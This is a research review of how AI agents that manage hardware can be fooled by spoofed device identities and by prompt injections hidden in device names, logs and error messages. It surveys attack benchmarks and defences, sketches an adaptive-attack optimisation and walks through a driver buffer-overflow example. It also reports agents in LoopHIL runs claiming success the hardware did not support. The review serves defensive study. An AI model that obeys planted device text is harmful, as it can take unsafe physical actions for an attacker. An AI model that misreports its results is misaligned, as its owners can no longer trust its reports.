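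The team condensed records that volunteers in more than 6,000 homes contributed between 2019 and 2022 into about 216,000 device profiles. Owners had not labelled more than half of the devices, so the team had a larger model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, name the maker in each profile. The team then trained LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on those answers, first on 35,000 profiles that contained clear clues and then on the full set.

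The trained model's top answer counted as correct 98.69% of the time across 2,015 vendors. This is the most lenient of several scores, because it accepts brand aliases, such as Google for Nest, and any other answer that the team judged plausible. Only 70.4% of answers matched the label exactly, and another model had produced the labels. The model scored 93.20% on 245 devices that experts had labelled by hand, which is a better guide to its accuracy. Fingerbank, a commercial service that looks up device details in a database, scored 28.69% on the same devices.

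The model also correctly identified 118 of 132 devices from makers that were not in its training data. A lookup table would have no entry for these devices. For devices that report their identity truthfully, then, weighing several clues works much better than matching a few codes.

Web searches made identification worse in some of the team's early trials. The team measured how closely GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed with the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model scored 0.82 with step-by-step reasoning, but the score fell to 0.27 when the team added search results to the prompt. Mahmood and colleagues say marketing language in the results diluted the useful clues. Octopus also searches the web to identify devices. Its searches may work better because a USB product name is a better search term than a fragment of a network address,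 but its trials did not compare identification with and without the search.

### What one false clue does

Mahmood and colleagues tried a few hand-made deceptions, and the model named the right maker every time. In one, the owner's label falsely called a Ring doorbell a TP-Link smart plug. The network addresses, the software and the device's own announcements still pointed to Ring, and the model answered Amazon, which owns Ring. In another, a Wyze camera used the network name "nursery-monitor", which was a mild test because the false name doesn't suggest a different maker.

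They also altered the internet domains that a Google Nest camera contacted. They added one belonging to Ring, misspelled a Google domain, and replaced a Nest address with a similar Ring one. The model's answer was "Google" in all three cases, but the manufacturer code in the camera's network address and the owner's label still pointed to Google.

A more systematic test gave a more worrying result. The team falsified one field at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and counted how often the model's answer changed.

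| Field | Where the value comes from | Answers changed by a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Service broadcasts | Announcements the device makes on the local network | 61.7% |
| MAC prefix | Manufacturer code in the device's network address | 59.4% |
| Owner's label | A person | 46.3% |
| Contacted domains | Internet services the device connects to | 40.6% |
| User agent | Software description the device sends to websites | 30.3% |
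| DHCP hostname | Name the device gives when it joins the network | 28.0% |

A single false value in either of the two strongest fields changed the model's answer more than half the time. The paper's later description, "partial robustness to single-field spoofing", therefore fits these figures better than the claim in its abstract that the model is robust to adversarial manipulation.

False clues also changed more answers than missing ones. Removing the MAC prefix changed 31.4% of answers, while falsifying it changed 59.4%. For service broadcasts, the figures were 8.6% and 61.7%. The comparison is rough because only 72 of the 245 expert-labelled devices had any broadcasts to remove. Still, it makes sense that a model can work around a missing clue more easily than a specific, plausible false one.

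### When one device supplies every clue

Combining clues should help a model identify a device's maker, but it stops helping when an attacker controls too many of them. Suppose a model has six independent clues, each of which makes the true maker ten times more likely than a rival. If one clue is false and favours the rival by the same factor, the other five outweigh it, and the odds are still 10,000 to 1 for the true maker. If an attacker controls five of the six, the odds are 10,000 to 1 for the rival, and the model would be very confident in the wrong answer because nearly all its evidence agreed.

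The mistake in the second case is to treat the clues as independent. Five clues from one device count as one piece of evidence, and their agreement shows only that the attacker was consistent. In the table above, every field except the owner's label comes from the device or depends on what it does. The domains are harder to fake for a commercial camera that needs its maker's servers to work, but a device that an attacker built can contact any domain.

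Real profiles also contain fewer clues than the example. Of the 245 expert-labelled devices, 243 had a MAC prefix, but only 66 had a user agent and 35 had a DHCP hostname. A single false clue could therefore easily decide the answer, which may explain much of the effect in the systematic test. Mahmood and colleagues did not falsify all the fields together, but a consistent set of false values would presumably do more damage than any single field did.

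A USB descriptor is even easier to fake, because one piece of firmware supplies all of it, and values copied from a genuine product will always agree with each other. Evidence that contradicts the descriptor has to come from outside the device, such as from a purchase record.

Confidence scores are unlikely to catch a good copy either. The team tested a rule that flagged a device as uncertain if its profile was too far from the typical profile for the maker the model had chosen. The rule flagged about 15% of devices and raised accuracy on the rest by only 0.44 percentage points. A spoofed device that copied a common product would presumably pass, because its profile would be close to the typical one. The model's written explanations also call for caution. Mahmood and colleagues describe one that attributed a Lenovo device to Intel because of an acquisition that never happened, and they warn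 that the explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Octopus records explanations of this kind for people to audit.

LLaMA 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is small by current standards. A newer model might well handle conflicting clues better, so the percentages may not apply directly to today's agents. But even a stronger model can't expose a false identity by looking for contradictions if there are none. Identifying the maker correctly would not be enough either. The team's model doesn't distinguish a camera from a thermostat by the same company, and knowing that Lenovo made a webcam doesn't reveal whether its firmware is malicious.

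## Device text that a model obeys

A device that reports its identity accurately can still deliver an indirect prompt injection through a text field, such as its product name.

### How device text reaches the prompt

| Text | How it reaches the model | What conventional software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| USB product, maker and serial strings | The agent runs a command that lists attached hardware | Displays or stores them, and picks a driver by the numbers |
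| Wi-Fi network name | The agent scans for networks in range | Shows it in a menu and compares it with saved names |
| Bluetooth device name | The agent scans for nearby devices | Shows it in a menu |
| Sensor description | The agent queries a database of readings | Stores it beside the reading |
| Log line | The agent reads the log to find a fault | Adds it to a file |
| Error message | A failed command returns it as output | Displays it, and usually acts on a separate error code |

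A conventional driver handles device text as bytes to copy, measure or compare. A string of the wrong length can crash a badly written driver, but the meaning of the words doesn't affect it. A language model responds to that meaning, and a coding agent can turn the model's response into a command.

An attacker can set some of these fields without touching the computer. The PROBE stage of Octopus listed the Wi-Fi networks in range, and a neighbour can give a network any name that fits in 32 bytes. A Bluetooth name can be up to 248 bytes long, and a USB string about 126 characters. Even within these limits, a short instruction can send the model to a longer one elsewhere. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) includes this method in its list of injection types.

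### The nearest tests to a USB descriptor

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an AI agent read an instruction placed in a USB descriptor, Bluetooth name, Wi-Fi network name or smart-home device name. The risk from these fields is therefore an inference, and nobody has measured its size. The closest results come from other short fields that software passes to a model.

Imperva's *WP Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes an attack through the name of a shared contact. The screen showed only the first characters of the name, but OpenClaw, an AI agent, passed the full name to the model. The hidden part was an instruction to install a program from a web address, and the attack succeeded. The name was the only contact field that OpenClaw always shared with the model. Device menus also tend to shorten long names, so a person checking a list of attached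 hardware could miss an instruction hidden in a device's name.

Text in a short field can also lead to a physical action. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When the victim asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming meetings and then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The researchers rated the harm as minor because the owner could easily reverse it.

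Attacks through sensor descriptions have only been shown in a demonstration. Starlog's *When Your Smart Fridge Hijacks Your AI* describes a deliberately vulnerable teaching laboratory in which a temperature sensor sends an instruction in its description field. The message passes through a broker, a streaming system and a database, which check at most that the description is text. A model with access to the database then reads it. The article gives no success rates. It notes that an attacker needs a way to get stolen data out, so blocking the agent's outgoing connections reduces the harm. Blocking those connections would not help if the instruction were to move an attached motor.

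*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests instructions that reach a robot's model through its observations rather than its task. The researchers added the text directly to the list of observations. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real robot would have to read the words through a camera and would make mistakes. A descriptor reaches the model as exact characters, so these reading errors wouldn't lower the success rate.

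### Logs and error messages

In Octopus's maintenance stages, the agent acts as a kind of debugging tool. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in a similar role, with access to cloud-service logs and tools for running commands. Shah planted commands, often disguised as documented fixes, in 32 logs and reports, and ran each case five times. The test program intercepted the models' commands before they could take effect.

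Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 53.8%, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the trials but none when the logs were harmless, so the planted text probably influenced it. The effect on Opus is less clear, because it issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials with planted text and in 18% of trials without.

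An attacker can get text into such a log without an account on the system, because error messages usually quote the input that caused the error. This suggests that a device could return a malformed value that the driver then copies into the log. Telling the models not to carry out any fixes cut the rate to 30.0% for Llama and below 2% for the others, but HEAL couldn't work under that instruction because its purpose is to carry out fixes.

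Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts without the surrounding log. Shah attributes the misses to the log's timestamps and service names, which make an instruction look like routine operational material.

### Which wording works

The best-known injection, an order to ignore all previous instructions, is now often the weakest. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, review security logs in which an attacker had written some fields, such as attempted usernames. Such an order never made the model label an attack harmless, but a note falsely attributed to a security administrator did so in 68% of cases.

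Summaries were more vulnerable. A fake end-of-log marker followed by a false verdict distorted 96% of them, usually by making the model omit or downplay the attack. A monitor that looked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these distorted summaries. IDENTIFY similarly condenses a long hardware list into a few entries, so a forged marker in a product name might make it omit a device or accept a false description. Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence, which restricted the model to a few fixed answers, lowered the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. They tested only one model.

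False facts are even harder to resist. Watson and colleagues tested models on six tasks, one of which was writing maintenance orders from equipment sensor logs and technicians' notes. On that task, injections that told the model to change a fact succeeded in 97% of trials, while injections that told it to omit something succeeded in 27%. They suggest that a false correction resembles an ordinary request, because people often tell a model that some detail is wrong. A device could make a similar false correction with a note in its product name giving a different model number, which an agent could accept without disobeying anyone.

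Attackers and website owners already put instructions where only machines will read them. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines and confirmed about 15,300 injections. More than half of the injections that site operators had added themselves were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with every page and browsers don't display. Many network cameras and routers run a small web server, so they could also send injections in their headers.

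When the team tested injections on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to 0.2–1.1% when the page's structure was kept. But 99% of the collected injections were direct attempts to override the task, the form that failed in Pandey and Bhujang's classification test. The low rates may therefore reflect the current wording more than what a careful attacker could achieve.

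### Six defences compared in NetInjectBench

The most detailed comparison of defences comes from computer networks, where agents read tickets, alerts and logs much as a hardware agent reads device text. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 scenarios: 80 with an attack in the text, 40 with harmless text, and 10 in which a genuine record approved a major change to the network. In each scenario, three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each chose one of six simulated tools, so the 80 attack scenarios gave 240 attack instances.

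Half the attacks were blunt orders, and the other half imitated authority, for example with a fake approval or an urgent notice from a supplier. Without a defence, the blunt orders led to an unsafe action in 67.5% of cases and the imitations of authority in 97.5%.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, all models | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 96.3% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
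| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Warning before and after the text | 21.7% | 56.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 18.3% | 48.8% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Second call to the model as judge | 10.0% | 28.8% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Static block on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Gate that checks trusted records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

How well the prompt-level defences work depends heavily on the model. Markers around the untrusted text nearly eliminated unsafe actions by Llama but left Qwen acting unsafely about half the time. The judge, a second call to the same model, did better because it received the proposed action but not the attacker's text that had prompted it. However, it could not check whether anyone had approved the change.

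The static block refused every configuration change, including approved ones. The remaining 5% were 12 cases in which the model looked up the network's internal layout, a sensitive read that the block didn't cover. Similarly, a hardware agent whose motor commands are blocked could still take a photograph it shouldn't.

The gate is an ordinary program that treats the model's choice as a proposal. Before it allows a configuration change, it checks for a record that shows current approval, an open maintenance window and a change request number. The tool, the target device and the exact change must also match the record. If anything is missing or different, the gate substitutes a safe action. It allowed all the approved changes, and in a separate check it refused all 90 records with deliberate errors.

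The absence of unsafe actions in 240 trials is less surprising than it looks, because none of the attack scenarios had a valid record and a correctly written gate would therefore refuse the change every time. Shayoni and colleagues give a 95% upper bound of 1.58% for the true rate of unsafe actions. With no failures in n trials, the formula for this bound reduces to 3.84 / (n + 3.84), so it depends only on the sample size. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and the team states that the result holds only if the attacker can't alter the records.

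Hardware makes that assumption harder to satisfy. A gate might find a record that allows a certain camera to take pictures, but it would still have to verify that the attached device was that camera. If it compared vendor and product IDs, the device itself would supply one of the two sets of IDs being compared. The file that IDENTIFY writes would be an even worse source of records, because it is built from the device's own text. The Device Context Protocol, which has its own injection test, instead starts from a list that a person wrote.

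Labels that show where text came from need the same protection. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which forged labels made a stranger's comment look like a fix from a software project's maintainer. The coding agents asked the user before running the command, but they justified it by citing the supposed maintainer, so a user would probably have agreed. Human approval is weak protection if the person sees only the agent's explanation.

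NetInjectBench also stops after one action. In practice an agent acts, reads the result and acts again, so a harmless first action can retrieve text that causes a harmful second one. The gate's first option for a safe action is to fetch logs, and Shah's tests show that logs can carry instructions too. Blocking one attack could therefore lead the agent to another injection, although the gate would check the next command as well. The benchmark does not count a wrong diagnosis as a failure either, and the gate would not stop a device from persuading an agent to record a false model number.

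### How far the results apply to frontier models

The strongest models resist injection far better than the three in NetInjectBench. Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July 2026 results from a benchmark of indirect injection. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

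The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the benchmark to the security firm Gray Swan and reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. It also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Browser tests use web pages, so this result doesn't establish how often attacks would succeed through a serial number or a driver log.

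Attack success rates vary a good deal with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. VentureBeat reports the opposite pattern for the earlier Opus 4.5, with no successes in computer use, but attacks in coding succeeded within 100 attempts 63.0% of the time. The tests may have differed, so these figures are a poor guide to progress between versions, but they show that it is risky to apply a rate from one setting to another.

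Watson and colleagues gave small and large models the same tests. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three models about the size of those in NetInjectBench, 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet (the paper calls it Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another). The 82.5% in NetInjectBench would therefore greatly overstate the risk for the best models. But even Sonnet accepted false facts in 45% of trials, and GPT-4o accepted them every time.

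The weakness also affects larger and newer models. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, hid instructions in notifications, contact notes and invisible interface text on Android phones. Attacks on agents using the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 succeeded 75% to 82% of the time. With Qwen3.6, the rate was 54% in one agent framework and 15% in another, although the two sets of attacks weren't identical. Both the model and the program around it evidently affect the success rate.

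The findings about the static block and the gate should carry over to other models better than the percentages for prompts, because neither mechanism relies on the model. A stronger model would propose fewer unsafe actions, and the gate would apply the same rule to the rest. There is no direct figure for Octopus, which used Gemini 3 Flash. The closest model in Shah's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among the easiest to hijack.

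### Attackers who adjust

Most of these tests use attack text written in advance. A real attacker can study a defence and change the text until it works, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, did this against eight defences, including warnings in the prompt, markers around untrusted text, attack detectors and extra training. The adapted attacks broke all eight, succeeding more than half the time. Without any defence, one of the two agents had followed only 9% of the original attacks.

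The team kept the malicious instruction and added a string of characters to it. A program repeatedly changed parts of the string, looking for the version that made the model most likely to start its reply with a call to the attacker's tool. In mathematical terms, it minimised

L_attack = −log P(target reply | prompt, instruction and added string).

To evade a detector as well, the program minimised a weighted sum, α·L_attack + (1 − α)·L_detect, where L_detect is small when the detector classifies the text as harmless. One detector had caught 61% of the original attacks, but after this optimisation it caught only 1% of attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. The optimised strings were often gibberish, which a filter for unlikely text can spot, so the team used a method that produces more readable strings against that defence.

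These attacks assumed full access to the model and the defence, and the two models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. An attacker can't do the same calculations on a closed commercial model, and a USB string leaves little room for added text. But a device maker could buy access to that model and try thousands of product names before shipping a device. This is an inference, as none of the tests involved hardware.

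Fixed attack text also goes out of date. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated model, built from earlier research, predicted that direct orders to ignore instructions would succeed 92% of the time, but the real model obeyed none of them in the classification task. A developer who tested only those orders would have concluded that the system was safe, even though the forged administrator's note still worked in two cases out of three.

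Repeated attempts help an attacker even without a clever method. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. VentureBeat gives a 4.7% success rate for a single attempt on Opus 4.5, which would imply 99% after a hundred attempts. The reported rate after a hundred is 63.0%, probably because some targets resist every attempt, but this is still more than thirteen times the single-attempt rate.

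An attached device can retry many times. Octopus's daemon checked its server every 300 seconds in the long trial, so a device that logged a new message before each check would have 288 chances a day. It could also learn from some attempts, since a motor controller can detect when a command arrives. Rewording the message wouldn't get a command past a gate like the one in NetInjectBench, because that gate never reads the message. The attacker would have to change the records, impersonate a device that already has permission, or find a harmful use for an action the gate allows.

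## Drivers and libraries written or chosen by a model

Permission checks on an agent's actions do not protect the code that carries them out. Once the agent is allowed to use a device, the device's driver processes whatever the device returns, and a flaw in the driver can give an attacker access even if the model never receives malicious instructions. The agent may write this code itself or download it, and a hostile device can exploit either choice.

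### What a driver has to get right

A driver turns a request such as "read the temperature" into an exact sequence of signals. Most of the details come from the datasheet, the manufacturer's technical description of the device.

The driver needs the correct address for the device and for each of its registers, the small numbered memory cells through which software controls the device. Many sensors share a two-wire connection called I²C, on which each sensor has a 7-bit address. Some libraries expect that address shifted one bit to the left, so 0x44 becomes 0x88. *DS2Agent* requires code for such a library to make this shift exactly once. A driver that skips or repeats the shift will contact the wrong device or none.

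Timing errors can be harder to notice. *LoopHIL*, which tests agents on radio hardware, gives the example of a program with a 0.5% timer error. It builds and starts normally, but the receiver accepts none of its packets. USB cameras and microphones exchange data about every millisecond, and *µUSB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they time out and halt if the computer responds late.

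A driver also has to handle two programs using the device at once, and someone unplugging it in the middle of a request. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a Linux bug in handling device removal. A developer used an automated rule to convert seven drivers for indicator lights to a function that releases resources automatically. Four of these drivers registered the light under a parent device, so the registration remained after the memory it relied on was freed. The code compiled, and the bug stayed in Linux for more than four years.

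Finally, a driver must treat the values a device returns as untrusted. Ordinary use rarely reveals a driver that fails to do this, because a genuine device seldom sends a value that would expose the mistake.

### A reported length that exceeds the buffer

*DS2Agent* describes a common way to read a device. The driver reads a status value and, if data is ready, reads the data in a second transfer. It derives the length of that transfer from a field the device sent. The paper does not mention checking this length against the space available, although the generated code may do so.

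Suppose a sensor's datasheet gives a maximum of 32 bytes per message, and the driver sets aside a buffer (a fixed area of memory) of that size. The message's length field is one byte long and can hold any number from 0 to 255, so a hostile device can put 200 in it where a genuine sensor would put 24.

```c
uint8_t frame[32];
uint8_t len = read_length();   /* the device sends 200 */
read_data(frame, len);         /* 200 bytes go into 32 */
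```

The last line writes 200 − 32 = 168 bytes past the end of the buffer, and the C language does nothing to stop it. Those bytes overwrite whatever the program stores next, which might be another variable or the address of the code to run when the function ends. The usual result is a crash, but an attacker who chooses the 168 bytes carefully may be able to take over the program. The missing check belongs just before the last line:

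```c
if (len == 0 || len > sizeof frame)
    return ERROR_BAD_LENGTH;
```

With this check, the driver rejects the message before any data arrives, but other mistakes in the driver can still defeat the check. If the length includes a 4-byte header, the driver may subtract 4 to find the size of the contents. If a hostile device reports a length of 2, the message passes the check, but 2 − 4 stored in an unsigned 16-bit variable becomes 65,534. A driver that reads the length once to check it and again to use it can receive 24 the first time and 200 the second. If a device announces 24 bytes but delivers 5, the other 19 still hold whatever the buffer contained before, so a driver that returns all 24 passes old data to the agent.

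On USB, the host controller accepts no more data than the driver requested, so the overflow occurs when the driver uses a length supplied by the device to decide how much to request or copy. Experienced programmers still make this kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues list a 2025 Linux USB flaw, CVE-2025-38680, in which a missing length check let code read outside the intended memory.

Octopus writes its server in Python, which checks the bounds of its own arrays, so this overflow should not occur in the generated code. The risk remains in the C and C++ libraries that Python calls. A 4-byte length field can also specify 4,294,967,295 bytes, and a Python program that tries to read them all may wait indefinitely or run out of memory. These are inferences from how Python works.

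### How well models write drivers

DS2Agent prepares each device before an agent needs it. One part of the system first works out expected values from the examples and formulas in the datasheet. Another part builds a structured description of the device and a portable C driver, and an independent verifier compares their output with the expected values.

In a trial with ten devices, an agent with these materials used 72.9% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) to produce a working build than an agent with only the datasheet and the board's standard software. The average time to the first successful compilation fell from 737 seconds to 25. However, the faster agent received a finished driver, and *DS2Agent* does not count the work of preparing it. The result therefore measures the saving from reusing a driver, and successful compilation shows little about the driver's quality.

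Three small applications provide better evidence of quality. One switched on a fan above a set temperature, one levelled a platform, and one disconnected a load when the current rose too high. Both agents wrote programs that passed the functional checks for all three, though the agent without DS2Agent's materials took longer.

*LoopHIL* sets harder tasks, in which a transmitter, a tag and a receiver must work together. Six models attempted four tasks each, once with an ordinary coding agent and once through LoopHIL, which adds measuring instruments, purpose-built tools and expert notes. Completion rose from 54% (13 of 24 runs) to 79%, and the number of models that completed the hardest task rose from one to five. The hardware was attached in both conditions, so the gain came from LoopHIL's additions, though the test can't show which mattered most. In seven of the ordinary runs, all by the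 two small models, the agent reported a success that the hardware did not support, so an owner who relied on its report would have accepted the driver.

Yang and colleagues tested whether models can maintain existing drivers. Linux often changes the internal functions that its drivers call, and one change to the most widely used library can now affect about 5,300 driver files. The team collected 316 real cases in which developers had updated a driver after such a change. In 134 of them, the old driver no longer compiled. In the other 182, it still compiled, but the developers had moved to a newer, recommended method.

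| Model | Old driver fails to compile: patch compiles | Patch matches developer's | Old driver still compiles: patch compiles | Patch matches developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 79.1% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.4% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.1% | 32.8% | 76.9% | 3.3% |

A match here means that the two versions are identical or that a comparison tool found them equivalent without extra assumptions. This measure undercounts good patches because a bug often has more than one correct fix. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, so the table is not a fair ranking.

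The team then reviewed by hand the 103 DeepSeek patches that compiled but differed from the developer's source. They accepted 49 and found new defects in 27. Another 23 missed the required change, and four made only part of it. Of all 162 compiling patches, including the 59 identical to the developer's, about one in six introduced a defect.

The low scores in the right half of the table matter more for security. A compiler error alerted the model when the old driver failed to compile, but when the driver still compiled, the model had to notice the problem unprompted and seldom did. When Yang and colleagues told DeepSeek which old functions to look for and where, its matches rose from 3.3% to 10.4%. A missing length check also produces no compiler error, so models may overlook it too, though the study did not test this.

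*LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (Kharlamova, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, produced patches that compiled for 56.4% of 55 driver updates. The two studies used different cases, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure progress. In *AI-Driven Device Driver Generator*, Fugiel, Klimczyk and colleagues claim that their tool shortens driver development for laboratory instruments from weeks to hours, but they work for the company that makes it and report no measurements. They acknowledge that the tool sometimes used the wrong command keyword.

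### Code that works and code that resists attack

A functional test sends a driver the input that a genuine device would send. Even without its length check, the sensor driver above would pass these tests, because a genuine sensor never reports more than 32 bytes. Only a test in which the device reports more than that would expose the flaw. Kharlamova and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious intent from their threat model, and Yang and colleagues compare the code without running it against hardware.

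*HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the security of such code. The benchmark has 924 tasks, 599 for chip designs and 325 for firmware in C. Each task has functional and security requirements. The model receives only the functional requirements, but the tests check both. In one example, a model wrote code for a settings register that should become read-only once locked. The register worked in ordinary tests, but writes through DMA bypassed the lock.

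| Model | Functional checks passed, first attempt | Security checks passed, first attempt | Functional, after feedback | Security, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.9% | 42.5% | 97.7% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7% | 40.0% | 97.3% | 45.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91.7% | 37.5% | 97.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 73.7% | 28.1% | 95.9% | 39.6% |

The feedback in the last two columns covered only functional faults and code problems. With this feedback, the code worked almost perfectly but still failed most security checks. Octopus gives its agent similar feedback, because its automatic checks cover syntax and whether the server runs. This suggests that its repair loop would also make the code work without making it much safer.

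Chen and colleagues found that generating several versions did not solve the problem because models often repeated similar weaknesses in independent attempts, so a second draft by the same model is a poor check on the first. Models that were better at general coding did not score significantly better on security when they were given no security instructions. A more capable agent may therefore write a driver that handles more devices but is no harder to attack.

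Security instructions helped the stronger models a good deal. A general reminder raised the scores of several closed models, and naming the kinds of weakness to avoid raised them further. Smaller open models improved little. The stronger models can evidently write many of these protections but leave them out unless instructed. This is a reason to add explicit rules to an agent's instructions, such as "compare every length from the device with the buffer size". The low scores also partly reflect how little the original requests specified.

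The figures apply to drivers only indirectly, because the C tasks ask for firmware and Chen and colleagues describe no test in which a hostile device sends data to the generated code. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest first-attempt scores, perhaps partly because it also built the benchmark. Experts audited a sample of 100 tasks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the gap of around 50 percentage points between function and security is too large for these limitations to explain.

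### What testing finds in drivers that people wrote

People also write drivers that trust devices too much. Besides the missing length check, Zhang and colleagues list other flaws in Linux's USB software, including a division by zero that a malicious device can trigger and a camera driver that releases the same memory twice. The automated tool that found more than 40 USB driver bugs in 2017 used fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual or malformed inputs until it fails.

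Fuzzing a driver requires a real or simulated device, and buying thousands of real ones is impractical. *Bridging Kernel Drivers and Virtual Device Models with LLM-Powered Automation* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 13,000 supported devices on PCI, the internal connection for expansion cards, but fewer than 130 simulated models in popular emulators. The paper's tool, DevGen, uses a language model to write the missing simulations.

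DevGen extracts the identifiers a driver accepts, the register layout and the driver's start-up steps from its source code. The model uses these to fill in a template for a virtual device in QEMU, a program that simulates a complete computer. DevGen then gives the model compiler errors and start-up logs, along with examples of earlier repairs. The process ends when Linux reports that the driver is in use, so the virtual device only has to behave well enough for the driver to start.

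The team tried 50 randomly chosen drivers with three models. At least one model produced a usable device for 44 of them, sometimes after a person had changed a line or two. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, produced usable devices for 34 without help. For 12 of the 50 drivers, fuzzing with the new device reached substantially more code. Fuzzing also triggered seven previously unknown crashes. Linux maintainers have confirmed four, and the other three are under review.

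DevGen's results do not show that these drivers resist hostile devices. In the case that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the dangerous number came from a program on the same computer, and the virtual device only made the faulty code reachable. A test for hostile devices would need a virtual device that sends false values, such as a length of 200. USBFuzz, an earlier tool for testing USB drivers, sends malformed data from the device's side. DS2Agent runs its drivers against a simulated connection to check that they follow the documented protocol, and a tester could presumably make that connection return false values too.

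Human-written and model-written drivers can both have bugs, but they are not equally risky. Millions of computers run the same Linux camera driver, so one fuzzing campaign or bug report can lead to a fix for all of them. Octopus writes a new program for each computer and may rewrite it during repairs, so nobody else will test that exact version. This variety might hinder an attacker who needs to know exactly how a program uses memory, but it would offer little protection if models keep leaving out the same checks. DS2Agent partly avoids the testing problem by reusing one portable driver unchanged on different boards and recording its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A team could review and fuzz that driver once, then confirm that each board has the same copy.

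### Deriving a driver instead of writing one

Two other methods limit what the driver can do by deriving it from something more reliable than a model's judgement.

Termite-2 (2014) needs someone to write a formal model, a precise mathematical description of the device and of what the operating system expects from its driver. It then treats writing the driver as a game in which the driver tries to reach a goal, such as sending a packet, while the device may respond in any way the model allows. If Termite-2 finds a strategy that always works, it turns the strategy into a driver.

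The guarantee covers only the behaviour included in the model of the device. If the model limits the sensor to reporting at most 32 bytes, a driver without a length check is correct. If it allows any value from 0 to 255, the driver must, in principle, handle 200 safely. Protection against a hostile device would therefore require a model that includes hostile behaviour as well as the behaviour in the datasheet. This is an inference from the method.

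µUSB derives a small driver by recording a large one. Its purpose is to let software inside TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors, use USB devices without relying on the main operating system. The process has three steps:

1. A developer runs the ordinary Linux driver with a genuine device on a trusted machine and asks for one operation, such as capturing ten pictures. µUSB records every exchange, then repeats the operation at least ten times with varied inputs.
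2. µUSB compares the recordings to separate the values that never change from those that do. It also analyses the Linux source code to work out how the changing values depend on the inputs. The result is a template for that one operation.
3. At run time, a program of about 500 lines follows the template. If a value that should be constant differs, it stops, resets the device and tries again. If the problem persists, it reports an error.

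This process reduced more than 434,000 recorded events to 59 steps for one camera. Zhang and colleagues produced eight templates for six devices, including two cameras, a storage stick and a keyboard. The stick read data at 16.3 MiB per second with the templates and 17.4 with the full Linux driver, but it wrote data faster with the templates.

| Method | What someone must supply | What it guarantees | What happens if the device breaks the rules |
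|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation by a model | A datasheet, a description or only the device | Nothing beyond the tests the code has passed | Depends on which checks the model wrote |
| Termite-2 | A complete formal model | A correct driver for the device as modelled | The guarantee no longer applies |
| µUSB | A sound existing driver, a genuine device and a trusted recording machine | The recorded operation, as reliable as in the original driver | The driver stops if a fixed value or expected event differs |

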